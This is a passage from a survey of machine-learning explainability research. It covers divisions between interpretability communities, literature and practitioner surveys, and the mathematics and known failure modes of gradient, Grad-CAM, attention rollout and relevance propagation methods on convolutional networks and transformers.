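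According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), members of the newer community argued that their focus on detailed mechanisms gave deeper insight into model behaviour. One result from 2022 supports this. NLP researchers had described what individual attention heads do, while the newcomers explained how pairs of heads work together to continue a repeated pattern, so that after "ABABA" a model predicts "B". Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that this went beyond earlier work. Nanda has conceded that his colleagues still don't engage much with specialised NLP venues, but the ACL's former restrictions on preprints discouraged them. The newcomers also brought money and students to a subject that had often struggled to attract an audience.

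The money and students led the older group of NLP researchers to call their own work "mechanistic", to signal that they were taking part in the same discussion. This gave the term its broad cultural meaning. Meanwhile, the newer community adopted gradient-based feature attribution, the kind of method Olah had coined the term to exclude.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, however, say that academia has not broadly adopted the label. When they searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, "explainable artificial intelligence" returned 1,963 publications for 2024 and "mechanistic interpretability" returned 23. But they warn that such searches miss blog posts and papers by researchers who do this work without using the name. Searches of medical databases overcount instead, because the phrase brings up papers about biological mechanisms. The label is now common at machine learning conferences.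 Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed the literature and found that 8% of explainability papers at ICML 2023 gave mechanistic interpretability as their main topic, compared with 30% at ICLR 2025.

The split left other words with two meanings. In most of machine learning, a "feature" is part of the input, such as an applicant's income, or a representation of the data. In work on sparse autoencoders, it is a concept that the network represents internally. Saphra and Wiegreffe think researchers usually settle disputes over what a word means by arguing in shared venues, which these two groups lacked for a long time.

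### Early counts of words and citations

Several researchers have tried to measure how divided the field is. The older measurements are mainly of historical interest because they predate most current work on language models.

In *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (2017), Doran, Schulz and Besold compared conference proceedings from 2007 to 2016 in NLP, neural networks, computer vision and cognitive science. They searched for strings such as "explain" and "interpret", then looked at which words were unusually frequent within 20 words of a match. Cognitive scientists used such terms far more often than the others, near words like "participant" and "task". The neighbouring words included "features" and "examples" in NLP papers, and "methods" and "algorithms" in neural network papers.

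The string search shows a difference in vocabulary but not much about explanation methods, because it can't distinguish an explanation of a model from a sentence that explains experimental results. Doran and colleagues acknowledge that cognitive scientists set out to explain the mind, which may be why they use the word so much.

Citations are better evidence of who reads whom. Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems*, searched for keywords such as "intelligible", "transparency" and "black box", narrowed the results to 289 core papers, and added 12,412 papers that cited them. Their network analysis found 28 significant clusters and nine distinct communities, including algorithmic fairness, cognitive tutors, and psychological theories of explanation. Some areas were closely connected, while others were mostly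 isolated. Gilpin and colleagues, who were also writing a survey that year, wrote that this analysis had found branches of psychology and social science that they hadn't identified as related.

*Four Years of FAccT* (2022), a study of a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, found a similar pattern on a smaller scale. The explainability papers form a cluster about as large as the one on fairness and machine learning, but with weaker links to the other clusters.

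*Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (Jacovi, 2023) covers a larger collection of 5,199 papers published up to the end of 2022. Jacovi began with papers that matched at least two of 20 keywords, then added others from hand-made reading lists and by following citations. In a check of 100 papers from the keyword search, 99 belonged. Recall is harder to judge, and Jacovi says the collection favours computer science, influential papers and papers that use the expected words.

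His results also show that the divisions between communities were weakening. The share of papers with authors from at least two fields was growing, and so was citation between fields. But computer scientists cited psychology papers on explainable AI more often than the reverse, and medical researchers mostly cited computer scientists. Citations could also be concentrated on a few works. When computer scientists cited law, 44% of the citations went to a single article, "Accountable Algorithms", and ten works received 32% of their citations to philosophy, so citing a field does not necessarily mean having read widely in it.

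The field labels in Jacovi's data are also unreliable. They come from an academic search engine, which labels "A unified view of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks" as psychology. Some of the apparent citations from computer science to psychology are therefore citations to other computer science papers.

By contrast, human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies how people use computers, may have become more separate from other fields. Chen (2023), in *HCI Papers Cite HCI Papers, Increasingly So*, examined papers from three HCI conferences between 2010 and 2020 and found that the more recent ones received a smaller share of their citations from other fields. Chen did not look at explanation research separately, but the trend could still matter to it, because HCI researchers test explanations on people more often than other researchers do.

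### What 617 recent papers claim

Moshkovitz and colleagues provide a more recent count of papers from three leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They describe the papers as dating from 2023 and 2024, though their detailed results also include ICLR 2025. They kept papers whose abstracts contained "explainability", "interpretability" or the matching adjectives, then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to select those mainly about explaining machine learning models. They used the same model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about the remaining 617 papers.

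| What the paper claims to do | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Propose a new method as its main contribution | 77% |
| Test the faithfulness of explanations | 56% |
| Propose a new evaluation metric | 17% |
| Give a formal definition | 11% |
| Include a user study | 11% |

Concept-based explanations, a category that includes sparse autoencoders, were the main topic of 31% of the papers. Mechanistic interpretability accounted for 19%, feature attribution for 18%, and training-data attribution for less than 3%.

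Moshkovitz and colleagues asked the language model what papers claim, because they don't trust a language model to judge whether the claims are true. To check its answers, they drew 25 paper-question pairs at random and answered the questions by hand. They agreed with the model on 22 of the 25 pairs (88%). With a sample this small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 70% to 96%, and the sample covers each question only about once.

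Errors at this rate would barely affect the finding that most papers propose new methods, but they could make the 11% figures very inaccurate. If the language model wrongly answered "yes" one time in ten, nearly all the formal definitions it found could be mistakes. It could also have missed many real ones.

The wording of the question about definitions is a bigger problem. The question was whether a paper contains a formal mathematical definition of what interpretability or explainability entails, but a paper can define its own goal exactly without defining either word. For example, a paper that gave an equation for the goal of a counterfactual explanation could still have received a "no". The 11% figure therefore probably understates how many papers define their goal precisely.

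The count also includes many papers that the argument isn't aimed at. Moshkovitz and colleagues criticize post hoc methods, but by their figures about half of the papers claimed to focus on models that are interpretable by construction, and only a quarter on post hoc explanations of black-box models.

They repeated the survey on papers from two neighbouring conferences, CVPR 2025 for computer vision and ACL 2025 for NLP. New methods dominated there too, and formal definitions were even rarer, at 0% and 4%. User studies were more common, at 19% and 20%. The survey did not cover HCI conferences, where Moshkovitz and colleagues note that user studies are more common. So there is good evidence that papers at machine learning conferences neglect human testing, but this isn't true of everyone who works on explanations.

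### What people who use the methods report

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed people with direct experience of explanation methods. They received 43 responses and based their main results on 34 of them, leaving out nine people who had used only interpretable models. Of the 34, 24 worked in academia.

The respondents named 40 different methods. Feature attribution was the most popular class, but its 24 mentions were spread over 16 techniques. Asked why they had picked a method, 18 respondents said it was easy to implement or well documented and 16 said it was popular, while ten mentioned rigorous research and testing. (They could give more than one answer.)

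Ways of checking whether an explanation was correct varied just as much. Fifteen compared it with expert knowledge, 13 ran sanity checks suited to the problem, 12 used a quantitative metric and four did a user study. Eight had not checked, and five of these assumed the explanation was correct because it matched their expectations. Matching expectations is a poor reason to trust a method meant to reveal unexpected model behavior.

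Together, the survey and the literature count suggest another divide, between what researchers publish and what people use. Feature attribution was the main topic of fewer than a fifth of the papers, but about 70% of the respondents had used it. Only four respondents had used mechanistic interpretability. The comparison is rough, because each respondent described a single recent project and some of those projects may be older than the papers.

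Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 people who work on explaining NLP models, most of them in industry and the rest in academic research. They contacted 94 experts to get this sample, and carried out the interviews between December 2023 and September 2024. All 15 had used LIME, SHAP or both. (SHAP is a feature attribution method that borrows a rule from game theory for dividing credit among players.)

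Seven of the 15 interviewees said "explainability" and "interpretability" are interchangeable, and the others distinguished between them. When asked to define each word, however, most gave similar definitions. Ten said explainability concerns a model's outputs, and ten said interpretability concerns understanding the model itself, including its inner workings. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka use the words similarly, with explainability answering "why?" and interpretability answering "how?".

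The practitioners used simpler and more consistent terms than the academics. Each group was small, so the difference could be chance, but it is plausible because data scientists have to be understood by colleagues and clients, while academics may have a professional reason to draw new distinctions. Most interviewees wanted common definitions, and several said the lack of agreed terms and standards made the methods harder to adopt. Dhaini and colleagues caution that their percentages describe only this sample.

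The two groups of users differ in how satisfied they are. In the survey, 15 of the 34 respondents said the methods had helped significantly with their goals, and another 11 said they had helped moderately. In the interviews, 11 of the 15 interviewees said the methods were not sufficient for their goals. These answers are compatible, since a method can help without being sufficient. Moshkovitz and colleagues also acknowledge that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to fill in a survey about them.

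### Whether definitions should come before methods

Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude from their two surveys that the field should have settled what its methods are for before developing them. Without an agreed goal to test against, new results accumulate but don't build on earlier ones.

One of their examples is the setting in LIME that limits how far the altered inputs may stray from the original. The explanation can depend on this setting, but users don't know what aspect of the explanation it is supposed to control, so they have no principled way to choose its value. In the survey, nine of the 34 respondents said it was unclear how to choose a method's parameters.

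Another example is a heatmap that correctly highlights a lesion on a mammogram. The heatmap is faithful, but it doesn't help a radiologist who has already found the lesion and wants to know about risk factors or what to do next. Moshkovitz and colleagues therefore want researchers to test whether an explanation helps its intended user with a particular task. They would accept automated metrics only after someone had shown that the metrics predict success on that task. They also want reviewers to treat a well-posed problem or a careful evaluation as a contribution in itself. At present, such work may lead to fewer publications than inventing new explanation methods.

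They are not asking anyone to stop developing methods. They exempt research on model internals whose main goal is scientific understanding. This exemption may cover much of mechanistic interpretability.

Moshkovitz and colleagues discuss three opposing views. The first is that the field is too immature for foundations. On this view, many existing methods are broken or misleading, so theorists who refine them may be wasting their time and would do better to discard those methods and explore. They reply that foundations can be goals and tests for methods that don't exist yet, and needn't be theorems about existing ones. The reply is fair, but it is hard to write a good test for a kind of explanation nobody has thought of.

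Others would argue that practitioners need help now, and that a rough method can give useful insights within months while foundational work may take years. Supporters of foundational work reply that sound principles are likely to be worth more in the long run than a series of small improvements. The surveys provide no evidence for or against this prediction.

The remaining view is that consensus can emerge from methods, as it did in deep learning. They answer that explanation research lacks a clear measure of progress. This is the strongest of their three answers, but it also weakens their own case, because if no one can measure progress, no one can show that it has been slow or that better definitions would speed it up.

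The surveys show a dispersed field, in which people use the same words differently, choose among dozens of methods with little guidance, and check the results in different ways or not at all. They don't show that this dispersion holds the field back. Comparing areas that have precise goals with areas that don't would help test that. Work on counterfactual explanations is an obvious candidate for the first group, but Moshkovitz and colleagues don't show that it has accumulated faster than work on heatmaps. They attribute the low use of quantitative metrics to the metrics' lack of proven relevance, but they didn't ask respondents why so few used them. The resources the metrics require, or unfamiliarity with them, could explain it equally well.

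Some dispersion may also be harmless. An engineer debugging an image classifier and a bank explaining a refusal probably should use different methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that some of the variety may reflect real differences between tasks, but their survey can't separate it from variety that comes from confusion.

The most direct evidence of harm is the duplicated work that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe, but definitions were probably not the main problem even there. Activation patching is a precise procedure, and a researcher could have recognised it in an older paper however either community defined "mechanistic". To avoid the duplication, the newcomers needed to read the NLP literature and the NLP researchers needed to know about the forums.

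## Gradient and activation-map methods, and the networks they were built for

Most of the heatmaps that Olah wanted to distinguish from his own work came from gradients, which measure how sensitive an output is to very small changes. Training a neural network also requires gradients, so explanation methods can reuse the existing software for computing them. Gradient methods follow the gradient back to the input and score individual pixels, while activation-map methods stop at a late layer and score coarse regions of the image. Both need access to the model's internals.

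### From the plain gradient to Integrated Gradients

The plain gradient method, often called saliency, takes an image x and a class, and computes the gradient of the class's score F with respect to each pixel value. It usually ignores the sign:

score of pixel i = |∂F(x)/∂xᵢ|

The gradient method produces a map as detailed as the image. It assumes that the gradient at this image shows how much each pixel mattered, which is wrong when the score has levelled off. Suppose the score is F = min(x, 1), where x is the brightness of one spot, so the score rises until x reaches 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, yet the score would drop from 1 to 0 if the spot went dark.

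Gradients in deep networks can also differ sharply between nearly identical images, which makes the maps speckled. SmoothGrad adds random noise to N copies of the image and averages their gradients:

SmoothGrad = (1/N) × Σ ∂F(x + noise)/∂x

This assumes the fluctuations are a nuisance. If the model really is that erratic, SmoothGrad describes a smoother model than the one in use. It also helps little with the bright spot, because moderate noise rarely lowers the brightness from 2 to below 1.

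Integrated Gradients needs a second image, the baseline x′, which is often entirely black. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real image, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by how far each pixel moved:

score of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + a(x − x′))/∂xᵢ da

For the bright spot, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is 0.5 × 2 = 1, equal to the whole rise in the output. In general, the pixel scores add up to F(x) − F(x′).

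*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 13 methods on eight networks, credits Integrated Gradients with two formal properties. Sensitivity means that if the image and the baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature receives a non-zero score. Implementation invariance means that two networks that always give the same outputs get the same explanations.

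Neither property determines which baseline a user should choose. The bright spot would score zero if the baseline brightness were 1 instead of 0. A black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero, however the model uses that pixel. Lee and colleagues' heart-rate test checks for this weakness. The half-faded images along the path may also be unlike any in the training data.

### Why gradient maps change on a transformer

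These methods can produce a map for any differentiable network, whatever its architecture. But the gradient passes back through the network's operations, so those operations affect what the map looks like.

ViT-B/16, a standard image transformer, cuts a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. It turns each patch p into a token e = Wp + b, using the same learned matrix W and constant b for every patch. By the chain rule, the gradient for the pixels in a patch is Wᵀ times the gradient for its token. The gradient map inside a patch is therefore a blend of patterns stored in W, and neighbouring pixels on opposite sides of a patch border get their gradients from different tokens. In a convolutional network, early filters usually overlap, so neighbouring pixels share many of the same gradient terms and the map has no patch borders.

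Attention windows may leave another pattern in gradient maps. The Swin Transformer computes attention only within small windows of the image and shifts the windows between layers. Nishankar and colleagues saw window-aligned texture in its gradient maps, but they call this a qualitative observation and didn't measure it. They also found that VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their average, was extremely unstable on Swin. They suggest this happens because the added noise makes tokens near a window's edge cross into the next window. That explanation is hard to accept as stated, because noise changes pixel values but not pixel positions.

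The bright-spot problem recurs with softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights that add up to 1. If a token has weight a, the slope of that weight with respect to the token's own score is a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when the weight is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when the weight is 0.99. When one token has nearly all the attention, the gradient therefore contains little information about why the token received it. The token still appears on the map because the gradient also reaches it through the content that attention passes on. Integrated Gradients can recover some of the missing information if the weight changes along the path from the baseline.

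### Grad-CAM

In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) aimed to produce maps that distinguish between classes. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, gave nearly the same picture for "tiger cat" as for "boxer" when applied to a photograph of a cat and a dog. Grad-CAM follows the gradient back only to a late convolutional layer, where each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly the filter responded at each position. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layers because they expected the filters there to respond to meaningful things, such as parts of objects, while still preserving information about their location.

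Let Aₖ(i, j) be the value of feature map k in cell (i, j), Z the number of cells, and y the class score before the network converts it into a probability. Grad-CAM first gives each feature map a weight, the average of its gradients:

wₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

It then adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative totals with zero, a step called rectification:

L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ wₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

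Rectification removes regions that count against the class, which often belong to another object. The output is a coarse grid, 14 × 14 for VGG-16 in the original paper. Software then enlarges the grid to cover the photograph.

In an invented example, a network has two 2 × 2 feature maps and outputs a score for "dog". The first filter responds to ears and the second to water.

| Cell | Ear map | Gradient | Water map | Gradient | Weighted sum | After rectification |
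|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Top right | 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0.4 | 3 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0 |

The gradients average 0.5 for the ear map and −0.2 for the water map. The top right cell therefore gets 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. Grad-CAM highlights the top of the picture, most strongly on the left, and leaves the watery corner blank.

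### When the map is exact

Grad-CAM generalises the earlier class activation mapping (CAM), which works only on networks that average each feature map and feed the averages straight into a linear classifier. Other networks need new layers and retraining before CAM can run, but Grad-CAM requires neither. In the comparison by Selvaraju and colleagues, modifying VGG-16 for CAM raised its classification error by about three percentage points.

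On a network that already has the structure CAM requires, such as ResNet-50, Grad-CAM is exact. If the classifier gives feature map k the weight vₖ, then, apart from a constant, the score is

y = Σₖ vₖ × (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

The gradient is vₖ/Z in every cell of map k, so averaging the gradients loses no information and wₖ = vₖ/Z. Swapping the order of the sums gives y = Σᵢⱼ Σₖ wₖ × Aₖ(i, j), so the cells of the combined map, before rectification, add up to the score.

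In the dog example, a network like this would have a gradient of 0.5 everywhere in the ear map and −0.2 everywhere in the water map. The weighted sums would be unchanged and would add up to the score, 2.2. Rectification would raise the total to 2.8 by removing the evidence against "dog".

The gradients in the table vary from cell to cell, so the network must apply a non-linear operation between the feature maps and the score, as VGG-16 does in its further layers. In that case, Grad-CAM is an approximation. It gives the top left cell 2.0, whereas that cell's own gradients would give 2.4.

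Even an exact map describes only the layer it comes from. A cell in a late layer usually draws on a larger area of the photograph than the square the software paints for it. Many recent networks end in a 7 × 7 grid, which is stretched to the size of the photograph, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels of a standard input. Nishankar and colleagues traced the square blocks visible in some Grad-CAM maps to this stretching. The blocks also appear for PVT-v2, a transformer without shifted windows, so Swin's shifted windows can't be the cause.

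### What a class token changes

ViT-B/16 computes its score from the final class token alone, not from an average of all the final tokens. Cheng (2025) points out that this leaves the other tokens in the last layer untrained. Changing one of these patch tokens doesn't affect the score, so its gradient is exactly zero and Grad-CAM with averaged gradients returns a blank map.

The usual fix is to take the tokens just before the last block's attention operation, when the patch tokens can still influence the class token. Software arranges the 196 patch tokens in a 14 × 14 grid and treats each coordinate of the tokens as a feature map. The formulas can then be applied, but they no longer break the score down into regions. Each patch now affects the score through the class token's attention to it, and averaging the gradients over all patches removes the differences in that attention. A patch that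 received almost no attention from the class token can still be highlighted if its activations match the averaged weights.

*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) raises two further problems. Grad-CAM treats each feature map as a separately meaningful visual pattern, but a token's coordinates need not correspond to such patterns. Earlier attention layers have also mixed information across the whole image, so a token may contain evidence from outside its own patch.

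Grad-CAM's formulas don't specify which values inside a transformer should replace the feature maps. Wall and colleagues list six candidates within each block, including the normalised tokens, the attention weights and the block's output. Grad-CAM's own weights can be computed from the gradients of either the patch tokens or the class token. With 12 blocks, this already gives 144 possible maps for one image and one class. Using the class token's gradients avoids the blank map at the end of the network, but the resulting map shows tokens that the classifier doesn't take as input.

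They computed these maps for a photograph of a terrier that ViT-B/16 had classified correctly. Some maps highlighted the dog, while others highlighted its surroundings or looked almost like a negative of the first group. An author could easily pick the most convincing map, perhaps unintentionally, and Wall and colleagues argue that readers often couldn't tell. They examined 175 papers that used Grad-CAM or a close relative on image transformers, and sorted them by the justification given for using the method on that architecture.

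| Justification in the paper | Papers |
|---|---|
| Cites only methods designed for convolutional networks | 101 |
| Justifies its own adaptation or cites a specific earlier one | 26 |
| Cites work with a suitable adaptation but doesn't say it used it | 18 |
| Cites only a software library that has not been through peer review | 17 |
| Cites nothing on Grad-CAM | 13 |

The sample comes from one search of a few publicly accessible venues in April 2026, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. A poor citation doesn't make a heatmap wrong, and many of these researchers may have used the library's standard recipe, which takes the tokens before the last attention operation. The audit still shows that "we used Grad-CAM" is not enough information to reproduce a transformer's heatmap.

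Some researchers have designed gradient methods for transformers instead of adapting Grad-CAM. *LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) computes the gradient of the score with respect to the attention maps in each layer, uses that gradient itself as the signal, and combines the signals across layers. It can't run on an ordinary convolutional network, which has no attention maps.

The difficulty comes from the class token, which some transformers don't have. Swin averages its final 7 × 7 grid of tokens before classifying, so Grad-CAM's assumption holds about as well for Swin as for ResNet-50.

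### Grad-CAM++ and a denominator near zero

In *Grad-CAM++*, Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) objected that Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients favours patterns that cover many cells. In their example, three feature maps of 80 cells each respond in 15, 4 and 2 cells, with a gradient of 1 where they respond and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM therefore gives them weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. If only the last map responds to a second, smaller dog, that dog nearly disappears from the heatmap.

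Grad-CAM++ replaces the average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients:

wₖ = Σᵢⱼ αₖ(i, j) × max(0, ∂Y/∂Aₖ(i, j))

αₖ(i, j) = D₂ / (2D₂ + S × D₃)

D₂ and D₃ are the second and third derivatives of Y with respect to Aₖ(i, j), and S is the sum of all the values in feature map k. Y is the exponential of the ordinary class score, which ensures that the higher derivatives aren't simply zero. To avoid computing them directly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume that the relevant layers are linear or use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. D₂ then equals Y × g² and D₃ equals Y × g³, where g is the gradient of the ordinary score. Wherever g isn't zero, the formula simplifies to

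αₖ(i, j) = 1 / (2 + S × g)

This is safe in a typical convolutional network because the denominator is always at least 2. ReLU leaves no negative values in the feature map, so S can't be negative, and only cells where g is positive contribute.

Nishankar and colleagues found that tiny changes to an image altered Grad-CAM++ maps far more than Grad-CAM maps on ViT-B/16 (17.2 against 1.9 on their measure of instability). They attribute this to a denominator in Grad-CAM++ that can come close to zero, which would turn small numerical differences into huge weights. They argue that under global attention, every patch affects the score through the same softmax, which produces many third-derivative terms with different signs that can cancel the D₂ term. With windowed attention, each position interacts with only a few others, so they expect the denominator to stay well away from zero and the two methods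 to be about equally stable. On Swin, which uses windowed attention, the two methods had nearly equal instability scores of 0.206 and 0.204.

A denominator near zero is a plausible cause of the instability. Values inside a transformer can be negative, so S can be too. In the simplified formula, if g is 0.02 and S is −99, the denominator is 0.02 and α is 50. If S changes to −101, α becomes −50. The simplification isn't strictly valid here, because softmax is neither linear nor a ReLU. When Nishankar and colleagues reran both methods on 100 images with a second implementation, Grad-CAM++ was still far less stable on ViT-B/16, so the instability isn't specific to one piece of software.

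The account is much weaker on global and windowed attention. The formula sums over the values in the feature map, while the third derivative concerns a single cell, so the number of terms is the same however far attention reaches. The experiment also can't test the prediction about windows. Nishankar and colleagues took ViT-B/16's feature maps from before the last attention layer, but they took Swin's from the end of the network, after all of its attention layers. No attention operation lies between Swin's feature maps and its score, so Swin's stability can't show that derivatives through windowed attention are more stable.

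They also cite MaxViT, which mixes information across the whole image and on which Grad-CAM++ is also unstable. But they took its feature maps from the end of the network too, so something else must explain that instability. Attention in earlier layers could still matter by changing the values that go into S. The most direct check would be the size of the denominator, which they don't report for any of these networks.

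### Two explanations for the failure on linear attention

Plain Grad-CAM works poorly on EfficientViT, a family of image networks that use linear attention. Ordinary attention compares every token with every other, so its computation grows with the square of the number of tokens. Linear attention drops the softmax and computes each token's output from a shared summary of all the tokens, so its computation grows only in proportion to their number. On the larger of the two EfficientViT networks in the benchmark, Grad-CAM's highest-scoring pixel landed inside a box around the object slightly less often than a random pixel would.

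Two papers from 2026 explain this failure in incompatible ways, although they share four authors. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a form of relevance propagation for image transformers, says that linear attention leaves no spatial feature map at the end of the network for Grad-CAM to use. It describes the resulting heatmap as nearly uniform. According to the benchmark paper, the feature map exists and has 7 × 7 cells, like Swin's, but is too flat, and the heatmap has a sharp peak in the wrong place.

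Only the benchmark's account is supported by a measurement. Nishankar and colleagues checked the shape of EfficientViT's final output, then measured how much feature strength varied across its cells, relative to the average. Over 20 images, this variation was 0.29 for EfficientViT and 0.56 for Swin. They also scored how concentrated each heatmap was, and Grad-CAM's maps were more concentrated for EfficientViT (about 0.75) than for Swin (0.46), which doesn't fit the description "nearly uniform".

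The main text of the HiLRP paper gives no measurement to support its claim, and the paper's own results are evidence against that claim. In the paper, Nishankar and colleagues report the same Grad-CAM scores for EfficientViT as in the benchmark. If the network had no final spatial map, Grad-CAM would have produced no heatmap to score.

So the map exists, and it is flatter than Swin's. It is less clear whether the flatness causes the failure. It could if the weighted feature maps nearly cancel, since small leftover differences would then decide where the peak falls, and the software stretches those differences to the full colour range. The benchmark's explanation for the flatness is that linear attention lets every position draw on the whole image. But attention in ViT-B/16 also covers the whole image, and its Grad-CAM peak usually falls on the object. Both papers used ready-made networks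 that differ in many ways besides their attention. A cleaner test would be to train two versions of one network, identical except for the type of attention, and compare their Grad-CAM maps.

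## Attention maps and relevance propagation

Grad-CAM needs feature maps, and a transformer has several candidates with no clear reason to prefer one. Attention weights look like a better starting point because the model uses them to combine information from different tokens. Relevance propagation uses more of the network, but it needs a rule for every operation.

### Attention rollout

Attention weights in a single layer are hard to interpret, because earlier layers have already mixed information from different tokens. A large weight at the position of the word "key" doesn't show that the word itself mattered. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the original tokens.

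An attention layer usually has several heads, which compute separate sets of weights in parallel. Rollout averages them into one matrix A_L for layer L, where row i contains the weights that token i gives to all the tokens. It also allows for the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, so each token keeps its old contents as well as receiving new ones. The recursion is

R_L = ½(A_L + I)R_(L−1), with R₀ = I

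where I is the identity matrix. Row i of R_L estimates what share of token i, after layer L, came from each original token.

Suppose there are two tokens and two layers, and both layers have the weights A = [[0.6, 0.4], [0.2, 0.8]]. Averaging A with the identity matrix gives [[0.8, 0.2], [0.1, 0.9]], which is R₁. Multiplying this matrix by itself gives R₂, and the entries in its first row are

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66

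0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.34

If the first token is the class token, rollout attributes 34% of its final contents to the other token.

We can read these numbers as shares because softmax makes every row of A non-negative and sum to 1. The averaging and the multiplication preserve both properties. Linear attention never computes A, since it avoids comparing tokens pair by pair. Swin computes a separate small matrix for each window and merges neighbouring tokens between stages, so matrices from different stages have different sizes and can't be multiplied.

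In rollout, the user reads the row for the class token. Swin averages its final tokens instead, so no single row corresponds to the answer. Nishankar and colleagues could run rollout on only one of the seven transformers in their benchmark, ViT-B/16. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) also omits rollout for a small Swin network. Someone could write windowed attention as one large matrix with zeros between the windows, treat merging as an average, and average the final rows. But that would be a new method with its own assumptions.

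Many language models use a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout on such models would favour early tokens unless users first corrected for how many tokens each position can attend to. When *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a generative model that takes both images and text, large artefacts appeared at the last two image patches instead. The paper suggests that the mask may be the cause.

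Rollout omits a lot even on the architecture it was made for. Its recursion doesn't depend on the class being explained, so a photograph of a cat and a dog gets the same map for either animal. It also ignores the content that attention passes on, so a token with a large weight but almost no content still gets a high score. Finally, it leaves out the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.

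*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists residual connections among the things attention rollout omits, but rollout's original recursion includes them with a fixed weight of one half. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) describes rollout's output as propagation under the method's own approximation, not as the exact evolution of the model's internal values.

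### Whether attention weights explain anything

Doubts about attention as an explanation are older than rollout. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) pointed out that in a recurrent network with attention, an input can also affect the output through the network's memory, so attention alone gives an incomplete picture.

The best-known exchange began in 2019, when Jain and Wallace reported in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention weights often correlated poorly with other measures of importance, and that very different weights could lead to the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the claim depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model. Substituting new weights in a trained model doesn't show that the model could have learned to produce them.

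Tests of rollout gave each side some evidence. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They measured each word's importance by blanking it out and recording how much the probability of the correct answer changed. In the last layer, the class token's raw attention weights had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these measurements, while rollout scores reached 0.71. So the weights contained useful information, but not in the form people usually display. On a larger model that classified film reviews, however, neither raw attention nor rollout had a correlation above 0.13 with gradient-based importance.

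Later papers mostly accept that attention weights are informative but incomplete. You et al. cite a finding that transformers can perform surprisingly well with hard-coded attention patterns, which suggests that much of their predictive power does not come from learned attention.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the measured effects of removing text to train a method for combining the attention weights of different heads. In one test, a language model answered questions from only the highest-scoring passages. The trained scores improved its answers more than plain averages of the attention weights did. Methods that remove text for every new example needed at least 32 runs of the model for similar performance. This is good evidence that attention weights can predict which text matters with little compute, but the method had to learn how the weights relate to importance from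 the measured effects of removing text.

### Conservation and the linear rule

Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015. The procedure starts with the score for one class, shares it among the neurons in the layer below, and repeats this until it reaches the input. Its central requirement is conservation:

Σⱼ Rⱼ (layer ℓ) = Σᵢ Rᵢ (layer ℓ + 1) = f(x)

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j and f(x) is the score. Because relevance is conserved, it has the same units as the score. If the score is 8 and an image patch has relevance 2, the patch accounts for a quarter of the score. The gradient maps in the previous section generally can't be read this way, though Integrated Gradients has a similar property relative to its baseline.

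In a linear layer, output i is the sum zᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼaⱼ, where aⱼ is an input and wᵢⱼ its weight. The basic rule shares relevance in proportion to each input's part of the sum:

Rⱼ = Σᵢ (wᵢⱼaⱼ / zᵢ) × Rᵢ

Suppose one output adds 2 × 3 and −1 × 2, giving 4. If its relevance is also 4, the inputs get 6 and −2. If later layers give it a relevance of 10 instead, the inputs get 15 and −5. The inputs' shares, here 1.5 and −0.5, always add up to 1, so the rule conserves relevance. In practice, software adds a small number ε to the denominator in case the output zᵢ is near zero. Both ε and any constant in the layer, called a bias, absorb some relevance.

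For a purely linear model, these scores match what You et al. call leave-one-out, the change in output from removing one feature. Relevance propagation needs only one backward pass, whereas leave-one-out needs another run of the model for every feature.

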